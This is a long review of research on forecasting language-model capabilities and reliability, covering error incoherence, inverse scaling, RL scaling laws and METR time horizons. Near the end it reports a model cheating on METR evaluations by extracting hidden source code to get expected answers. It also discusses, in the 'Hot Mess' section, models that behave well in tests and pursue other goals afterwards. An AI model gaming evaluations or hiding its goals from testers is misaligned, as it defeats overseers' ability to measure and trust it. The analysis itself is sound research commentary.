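In the 2023 comparison, the most influential text shared words with the query in the smallest model and themes with it in the largest. None of the later studies fully repeats this comparison. Ruis and colleagues provide some support, since the contrast between reasoning and factual questions was clearer in their larger model. However, they compared only two models, used the same method as the 2023 study, and shared a researcher with it, Juhan Bae.

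The evidence from Chang and colleagues is more independent because they used a different method. When they tested Wikipedia sentences, the most influential sentences stated the fact in question more often as the models grew or trained for longer. This suggests that, for facts, larger models rely less on loose associations between names and more on directly relevant text, not on more abstract text. The larger models also knew more of the facts, so the trend may reflect how well a model has learned a fact rather than the model's size itself.

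In *Under the Influence*, related constructions made up more of the top results for reflexive pronouns as training data increased, while results for the other grammatical properties changed less. The paper also used a larger model for the biggest datasets, so the effect of model size can't be separated from that of data. Dai and colleagues studied only one model size, but their results show that even a 67-million-parameter model learns a construction's grammar from sentences that don't contain it.

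The claim is plausible for reasoning and for themes that cross languages, but the evidence does not show that it holds generally. A stronger test would be to train models of several sizes, removing text with shared words from one set of runs and text with shared themes from another, and check whether removing the text with shared themes hurts the larger models more.

No influence study described here has predicted a new capability before a model acquired it. Grosse and colleagues came closest when they inferred the reversed-order failure from their scores, which other researchers then confirmed by fine-tuning, but that was a limitation of existing models. Dai and colleagues predicted which data mattered for abilities their models already had, and Lee and colleagues changed when an ability formed, but researchers already knew it would form. To forecast a capability, researchers would have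 to use scores from a small model or an early checkpoint to predict what a later model will learn, and then train that model to check.

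## Whether larger models are more reliable

A model that can solve a problem doesn't necessarily solve it every time. To decide what to entrust to the next model, developers need to forecast its failures as well as its abilities. Calling a model reliable can mean four different things:

- It has high average accuracy, so most of its answers are right.
- It is consistent, so it gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again.
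- It is calibrated, so its confidence matches its accuracy. When such a model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time.
- It fails only where people expect it to, so they know which answers to check.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question is consistent. If half of the correct answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are yes, a model that assigns 50% to both sides of every question is calibrated, even though its probabilities don't indicate which answers are correct.

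### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Average accuracy usually rises with size, but on some tests it has fallen. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) found this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where larger models did worse because they were better at imitating the false answers people give. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected eleven more such tasks through a public contest. In one, the model had to finish a well-known saying with an unexpected word. Larger models more often ignored the instruction and wrote the ending they had memorised. In others, the prompt contained an easier question that distracted the model from the real one, or examples that suggested a misleading pattern.

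Even larger models later reversed much of this result. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Jason Wei, Najoung Kim and colleagues tested PaLM models on the same eleven tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance fell with size and then rose again on six tasks, and kept falling on only four. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models have learned to answer the distracting question, and that only the largest can ignore it. Hindsight Neglect, the betting test on which GPT-4 reversed an earlier decline, came from this contest.

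The falling curves had turned upward by that size on most of these tasks but not on four, so a forecaster would have made errors by assuming either that they would all keep falling or that they would all turn.

### More answers and more wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that larger models with more training to follow instructions answered more questions correctly, but also gave many more wrong answers that looked sensible. Early models often avoided questions. The researchers tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. They classed each response as correct, wrong or avoidant, and counted refusals and answers that missed the question as avoidant.

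People also judged how hard the questions were and checked the answers. The models generally did better on questions that people found easy, but users could not trust the answers without checking at any level of difficulty. People often missed errors on hard questions. The larger models were more consistent, however, in that rewording a question changed their answers less.

Whether such models count as less reliable depends on what the errors are divided by. Here is an imaginary example.

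| Model | Correct | Avoided | Wrong | Share of attempted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Newer | 60% | 5% | 35% | 37% |

The newer model gives more answers, so it gets more wrong in total even though each answer is slightly more likely to be right. It is therefore better for someone who can check its answers, but worse for anyone who believes them all.

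Size may not be the main cause of the decline in avoidance, since developers also changed how they trained the models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that common tests reward guessing over abstaining. If a wrong answer loses no points, a model that guesses always scores at least as well as one that abstains. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident in its answer. Developers could therefore change how often a model guesses without changing its size.

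*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that calibration improves with model size in at least some settings. But OpenAI reported that GPT-4's confidence on exam questions matched its accuracy less closely after post-training than it had after pretraining, when the match was close. Kalai and Vempala (2024) argued that even a calibrated language model must sometimes make false statements about rare facts, because its training text doesn't contain enough evidence to tell the true ones from plausible alternatives.

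### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Unlike the studies above, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that repeat one mistake from models that make different mistakes each time. The aim was to find out how very capable systems are likely to fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal would repeat the same mistake, while one whose behaviour serves no stable goal would make different ones. The research came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

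They put the same question to the same model many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions i:

error incoherence = Σᵢ varianceᵢ / Σᵢ errorᵢ

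The randomness here comes from repeated attempts by one finished model, not from different training seeds.

The table gives a worked example of the Brier score for one question with options A to D. The right answer is A, and the model picks one option in each of ten attempts.

| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
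| A five times, B five times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A five times, B twice, C twice, D once | 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 66% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the second row, each B has an error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2 and each A has none, so the average error is 1. The average answer is half A and half B. The bias term is its squared distance from the right answer, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is variance.

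The model in the last row is by far the most accurate, yet it has the highest incoherence. High incoherence means that a model's remaining errors are irregular, not that it makes many errors or that its answers vary much overall.

### Model size and reasoning length

Hägele and colleagues collected 30 answers per question from each model. To study the effect of model size, they used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and grouped MMLU exam questions by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning, so they treated length as a measure of difficulty.

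Larger models were more accurate in every group. On easy questions, their errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence tended to stay the same or rise with size, because variance fell more slowly than bias, but this trend was noisy. Results were similar on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, incoherence on the hardest questions tended to rise with size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU.

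The arithmetic of the measure may explain part of both trends. Suppose a small model answers each of nine easy questions correctly in 80% of attempts and otherwise always chooses the same wrong option. It also answers a tenth question wrong every time, always in the same way. Its error incoherence, calculated with the Brier score, is 51%. If a larger model gets the nine right 99% of the time and still fails the tenth, incoherence falls to 8%, because almost all the remaining error comes from one repeated mistake. On hard questions, incoherence can rise as models improve. If a model goes from 10% to 40% right on every question, and its wrong answers to each question are always the same, its incoherence rises from 10% to 40% simply because it is right more often.

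Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than size did. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same incoherence when they reasoned for the same length, even though the larger ones were more accurate. Longer reasoning also went with more incoherence in Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, errors were more incoherent when models took more actions.

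Since models reason longer about harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher incoherence but about the same accuracy. Telling models to use a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced incoherence in every frontier model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning that a model produces unprompted may therefore be a sign of trouble with that attempt rather than its cause.

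Irregular errors are easier to correct than repeated ones. When the researchers averaged several o4-mini answers to a GPQA question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. For a yes-or-no question that a model gets right in 60% of attempts, a majority vote over 11 independent attempts is right about 75% of the time. A vote doesn't help with a question the model nearly always gets wrong, and it can't undo an action the model has already taken, such as deleting a file.

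### What incoherent errors imply about misalignment

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this conclusion depends on confusing the technical measure of incoherence with the everyday meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an incoherence close to 100%, but that doesn't show that it can't pursue a harmful goal effectively.

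The paper's side replied twice. In one reply, they accepted that the word had caused confusion, proposed the more precise term "cross-sample error-consistency", and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The paper now calls the measure "error-incoherence". In the other reply, they apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, arguing that a model with high variance and tiny bias would be safer because any unintended goal would differ from one attempt to the next.

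They also disagree about the effect of size. RobertM thinks most of the rising trends in incoherence are noise and points out that Gemma 3 became less incoherent with size on four of five groups of questions. According to the second reply, incoherence clearly rises in two of three main settings. One of these is a survey in which a few people ranked the intelligence of animals, organisations, AI models and famous humans, while others ranked their coherence. But the survey measured coherence by how well a single set of goals explains an entity's behaviour, not by the share of error due to variance.

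The other setting gives more direct evidence, though from tiny models. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They infer that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to carry out a long sequence of steps. RobertM replies that the small transformers missed the target because they lacked ability, so the result is weak evidence about a capable system that aims at something else.

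The hardest case for the measure is a model that behaves well during tests and pursues another goal afterwards. According to the second reply, such a model would show up as bias because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers didn't want. That is true only if the test includes the situations in which the model misbehaves. In ordinary tests, its few errors could all be irregular.

David Johnston, commenting on the post, offered a more modest defence. He argued that a capable system with a wrong goal should fail consistently, so irregular failures are some evidence against a wrong goal. He considered this evidence extremely weak for much more capable systems. That seems about right, because the tests had known correct answers and the researchers believed that the models' training objectives broadly matched what they were testing. The researchers expect bias to dominate where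 developers train a model towards a badly specified goal.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* (2026) questions the result on reasoning length. A longer chain of plausible reasoning might support more of the answer options than a short one, which might support only one or two. If so, the questions themselves would make longer answers vary more, whichever model was answering. The correlation could still help someone decide which answers to check, but it would not show that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal.

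### Errors that compound within a response

Variance between attempts doesn't show how one error affects the rest of an answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined this in long factual responses from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, with their reasoning mode off. Another language model with web search split each response into claims and checked whether evidence supported them. Chakrabarti then estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start of a response to its end.

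The paper's opening sentence is that bigger models are less reliable. By this, Chakrabarti means that errors rise by a larger proportion over the response:

degradation = (error rate at end − error rate at start) / error rate at start

A model that starts with few errors can score high on this measure and still be more accurate throughout. The table gives results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts. The last two columns follow approximately from the first two.

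| Parameters | Unsupported claims at start | Degradation | Unsupported claims at end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

The error rate at the end of a response falls with each increase in model size. The largest model makes fewer errors at the end of a response than the 1.7-billion-parameter model makes at the start. The error rate's rise from start to end, measured in percentage points, is greatest at 4 billion parameters, so beyond that size most of the apparent worsening comes from dividing by a smaller starting error rate.

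The headline figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, comes from a test on biographies. Degradation, the relative rise in the share of unsupported claims, was 5.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 229.6% for the 32-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model started with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so its degradation could not have exceeded 11%. The larger model's error rate also rose by more percentage points, from about 14% to 45%, but the smaller model's could have risen by at most 9.9 points. On both the biographies and a test about subjects from real chatbot conversations, the average share of supported claims was slightly lower at 32 billion parameters than at 14 billion.

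There is better evidence that errors cluster more in larger models. Among responses with both supported and unsupported claims, the 0.6-billion-parameter model made an unsupported claim 74% of the time after a supported one and 80% of the time after an unsupported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and 50%. Both rates were lower in the larger model, but their ratio was higher, at 1.71 compared with 1.08. Some of this clustering may occur because parts of a response cover difficult subjects, rather than because one error causes the next. Restricting the comparison to mixed responses removes part of that effect.

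To explain the clustering, Chakrabarti compared each model with a larger one, called the oracle. For each possible next token x, let

δ(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_oracle(x)

The average of δ² over the model's own predictions splits into a squared mean and a variance:

average of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

The mean measures how far the model differs from the oracle overall, and the variance measures how unevenly it differs across possible tokens. Both shrank as the models grew from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, but the mean shrank faster, so the variance's share rose from 31% to 49%. Hägele and colleagues found a similar result on hard questions, but they measured disagreement between repeated answers rather than disagreement with another model at each token.

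The variance of δ also stayed high for several tokens after a false claim began, while the model's own uncertainty returned towards normal within about one token. A monitoring method that relies on that uncertainty could therefore catch the first false claim and miss later ones. One such method, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies. Its signal was 28% to 34% weaker on unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a series.

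Chakrabarti reduced the variance of δ after the first error while keeping its mean fixed. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% across six models, which is evidence that the variance contributes to these claims. But the method uses the oracle's probabilities at each step, so it may also bring in facts from the oracle that the smaller model lacks. Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what such a correction could achieve and doesn't claim the method is ready for use.

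### Scattered errors and consistent false rules

Training data contain errors too, and whether a model learns to ignore them depends on their pattern. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one dataset, while in another all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

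The usual test checks whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. That can suggest a preference where none exists. If a model gives the correct answer 50% and divides the other 50% equally among ten possible errors, the correct answer wins every comparison by 50% to 5%, even though the model has only reproduced how often correct and wrong answers occurred. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible errors together:

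share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(errorᵢ))

A model that only copies the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. With 86 million parameters, the models gave correct answers 59.0% of the time when the errors were random but 48.8% when the errors followed a consistent false rule. The second score fell below 50% mostly because of the length of the answers. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on this dataset, but on a second dataset the preference appeared at 12 million parameters.

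The contrast persisted in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, where the share of correct answers was 55–57% against random errors and 49–51% against the consistent rule. Neither figure rose steadily with size. In another condition, the errors looked irregular, but a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. The models could learn that pattern, and the share of correct answers fell to 43–45%.

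These results come from a revised version of the preprint, which withdraws three claims made in the first version: that models prefer correct answers more strongly when the false rule takes more information to describe, that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. The remaining pattern has one exception, a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution. It lost to the correct answer, with a correct share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

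If the pattern holds for ordinary text, larger models will not necessarily stop repeating a widespread and consistent misconception. The misconception's frequency would also matter. When the consistent false rule appeared in 60% of the training examples, the models preferred it in 72% of comparisons. The link to TruthfulQA is only an analogy, because no production model has been trained this way, but both results concern consistently repeated errors.

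### Which kinds of reliability improve

Average accuracy improves most dependably with size. Even in the study in which larger models were described as less reliable, they usually made fewer errors. The inverse scaling tasks, on which larger models did worse, are exceptions, but on several of them performance recovered at still larger sizes.

Larger models are also more consistent, in that their answers depend less on how a question is worded. It is less clear that their remaining errors become more regular, and on the hardest questions they may become less regular. A forecast should therefore report the amount of variance as well as its share of the error, because that share can rise even as a model becomes more consistent overall.

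Larger models seem to be better calibrated after pretraining, but developers can preserve or lose this benefit in post-training, so a forecaster can't infer a model's calibration from its parameter count. The evidence is weakest for the claim that larger models fail only where people expect. In the 2024 study, larger models still made mistakes on easy questions, and in Chakrabarti's experiments, the model's own uncertainty predicted repeated errors less well than the first error.

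The newest released models in these 2026 studies date from 2025, and the clearest comparisons by size use models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the studies don't settle how current frontier systems behave on tasks that take hours. Small differences in accuracy per step matter a lot in such tasks, as they do in exact-match scores on long answers. Over 100 steps with independent errors, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of an error-free attempt from 37% to 90%. If errors cluster instead, the same average error rate leaves more attempts error-free, but the failed ones contain more errors on average. A forecast for long tasks therefore needs measures of success on whole attempts, such as the task lengths that a model completes 50% and 80% of the time, and not just accuracy per step.

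## Forecasts of frontier models from 2024 to 2026

For years, outsiders could roughly predict the next frontier model's capabilities from its pretraining compute. Each full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the last, and scores had risen with it. Pretraining compute became less useful for prediction in late 2024, when reinforcement learning began to let developers improve a model greatly without a larger pretraining run.

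### A better model from less compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training so useful that a developer could cut pretraining compute by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

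OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, post-training data and compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. The comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

Pretraining still worked as expected. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, and extrapolated to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5, which had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, scored on or above the trend. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's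 smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A forecaster could have predicted GPT-4.5's scores from its compute and still been wrong about what OpenAI would build next.

Compute for the biggest training runs was growing fivefold a year, or by a factor of more than 50 in two and a half years. But most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, so extrapolating that growth would have greatly overestimated the compute they used.

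Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then require much more total training compute. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders need an estimate of its training compute to check the forecast. OpenAI did not disclose that figure for GPT-4.

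The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks progress without using data on compute. It combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scores below come from two Epoch AI pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the last column is derived from those scores.

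| Model | Release | Index | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Rates calculated from single pairs of models are rough. Epoch AI puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The index kept rising when training compute fell, so extending a straight line through it would have given better forecasts than relying on pretraining compute. But the line doesn't show how much of the rise came from compute, data or new methods, so a forecaster who extends it has to assume that their combined effect will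 continue at the same rate.

### Predicting the rest of a reinforcement learning run

As developers spent more on reinforcement learning, they needed a way to predict its results as well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this formula to the share of problems a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1.7, the value for the longest run, a model has made 76% of the gain at twice C_mid, 91% at four times and 97% at eight times.

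The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of graphics-processor time). In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, excluding the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. The table compares the curve's ceiling with that of a power law, the kind of curve researchers use for pretraining. The actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

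| GPU-hours used in the fit | Ceiling from the saturating curve | Ceiling from a power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 0.74 |

In three shorter runs with the same recipe, the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015. The method also worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model, where a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the curve up to 45,000.

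These forecasts extrapolate a run already under way to two or three times the compute used so far, while OpenAI based its forecasts for GPT-4 on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Khatri and colleagues leave it to later research to determine how the curve changes with model size and pretraining.

The pass rate was also measured on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, it kept rising while scores on separate benchmarks stalled. The ceiling changes with the training setup, so it isn't a fixed limit on what the model can learn. Computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised it. Some recipes became unstable before they reached any ceiling. The forecast therefore applies only to a stable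 recipe that the developer doesn't change.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested such curves on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with one run on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps, then continued to step 350, at almost twice the compute. One was the saturating curve. In the other, the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles:

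R(C) = R₀ + b log(C/C_ref)

Here b sets the size of the gain and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Both formulas fitted the early data almost perfectly and often differed only beyond it, so a developer at step 200 could not have known which to trust. The mathematics run later stayed closer to the steady rise, while several scores in the mixed run levelled off, as in the saturating curve.

Predictions held up well for mathematics benchmarks and averages across benchmarks, but less well for coding and planning. When Qwen and Gemma models were trained on the same mathematics problems, many scores in other subjects rose for one family and fell for the other. An accurate forecast for the subject a model trains on is therefore weak evidence about its other abilities.

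Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, also found that short runs do not reveal the ceiling. But models with a lower loss after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the relation became more regular as that amount grew. Pretraining loss predicted these scores better than it predicted the scores before reinforcement learning. A loss forecast can therefore still help predict reasoning models' scores, at least when a developer produces them all with one recipe.

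The longest extrapolations come from outside language modelling. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested predictions at 10 to 100 times the compute used in the fits, including in the game Craftax. The fitted laws were accurate, but the best result for each compute budget did not follow a single power law throughout training, so a forecaster could not extend one curve indefinitely.

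### The best score a compute budget can buy

Outsiders cannot see a developer's training curves, but they can compare many released models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open-weight models and more than 2,000 new ones to study how high a model can score after post-training, given the compute used to pretrain it.

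Instead of the average score, they estimated a limit that 98% of models at each level of compute should stay below:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ C))

The constants y₀, L, a and b set the floor, height, position and steepness of the curve. In the fit, a model one point above the curve counts 49 times as much as a model one point below it. This pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models lie above it.

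Three tests, the last on models from early 2025, checked how well the limits held over time. In each test, the limits were fitted to one period's models and compared with the next period's. Each period after the first lasted three months. The table gives the results of these tests, along with the limits for 10²⁴ operations estimated without dividing the models by period.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Limit at 10²⁴ operations | On the next period's models |
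|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Held |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42.4% | Held |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56.3% | Held |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Held |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% | Somewhat too low in the earliest test |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition problems | 53.9% | Too low, most clearly in the earliest test |

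"Held" means that the share of new models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a looser standard than it sounds, because a 2-point error can mean that twice as many models as intended exceed the limit. The curve's average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On the measure used to fit the curve, its error was 21% lower than the flat line's.

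The tests also covered only compute levels that occurred in both periods, so they show that a limit can hold for the next few months, but not that it extends to larger models.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues then evaluated models that the public leaderboard had left out, including some released as late as March 2026. The old limits still held for most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. In a separate analysis by parameter count, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%.

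On MATH Level 5, the compute-based limit rose mainly at high compute. This is compatible with the huge improvement in small models, because developers can use much more compute on a small model by training it on more text. Reinforcement learning may also explain why the limits moved most in mathematics and instruction following, since programs can check many answers in those areas. Compute-based limits will probably fail first where developers have found a new way to train.

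### How METR measures a time horizon

A benchmark score is hard to translate into useful work, so METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the method. People with relevant expertise complete a set of software and research tasks, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, usually about eight times each. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

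p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β), so it can be much shorter than the 50% horizon, h. For GPT-5, METR first measured 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread of forum posts. These values imply a β of about 0.8, and on the same curve the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about half a minute. The 99% estimate is a long extrapolation, but it shows why a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance on work that must not go wrong.

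The 50% figure also doesn't show whether a model solves half of the tasks every time or all of them half the time, so it can't show how much retrying would help.

### Extending the horizon trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates from a larger set of tasks under the name Time Horizon 1.1. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, and the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. If growth is exponential, the horizon after t days is

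h(t) = 320 minutes × 2^(t/doubling time)

| Doubling time | After four months | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 14 hours | 91 hours |
| 4 months | 11 hours | 43 hours |
| 207 days, close to the older trend | 8 hours | 18 hours |

The first check on these forecasts came in March 2026, about four months after Opus 4.5 came out, when METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, twice the forecast from the older trend and somewhat above the forecast from the fastest one.

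One strong model is not enough to determine the doubling time, especially when the starting value is uncertain. METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 137 to 214 minutes after changing its tasks and software. At a doubling time of 89 days, that revision equals about two months of progress. A correction to the statistical model in March 2026 then lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

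The one-year forecasts are harder to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, so any estimate of a longer horizon depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. Even the slowest line in the table passes 16 hours within a year, so METR could no longer reliably tell whether growth was fast or slow.

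Cheating also made the estimates less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

By September, METR was using five individual tasks to judge how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research (METR, 2026). One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue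 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, models designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

Forecasters can also infer longer horizons from general capability scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. At 14 to 16.4 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Naam also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal index, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate is an extrapolation rather than a test result, and if it refers to 50% success, it lies between the fast and slow one-year forecasts.

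### Success on real research tasks

METR's original tasks all involved software or research, a limitation that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) set out to examine with data on other work, such as self-driving. Even within software, results on real work can differ from results on a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' own tasks without help:

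| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents could handle tasks of two to four hours with about 50% success, compared with at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. At 80% success, Naam estimates a time horizon of only 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. The horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

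Part of this gap comes from the way METR measures human time. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Even a full factor of ten would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. OpenAI's researchers also set tasks with unclear goals, which benchmark designers try to avoid.

How fast models progress on real tasks depends on the success rate required. If success falls with task length along a logistic curve, the increases in the table imply that the length of task models can manage doubled every two and a half to five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. But Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October.

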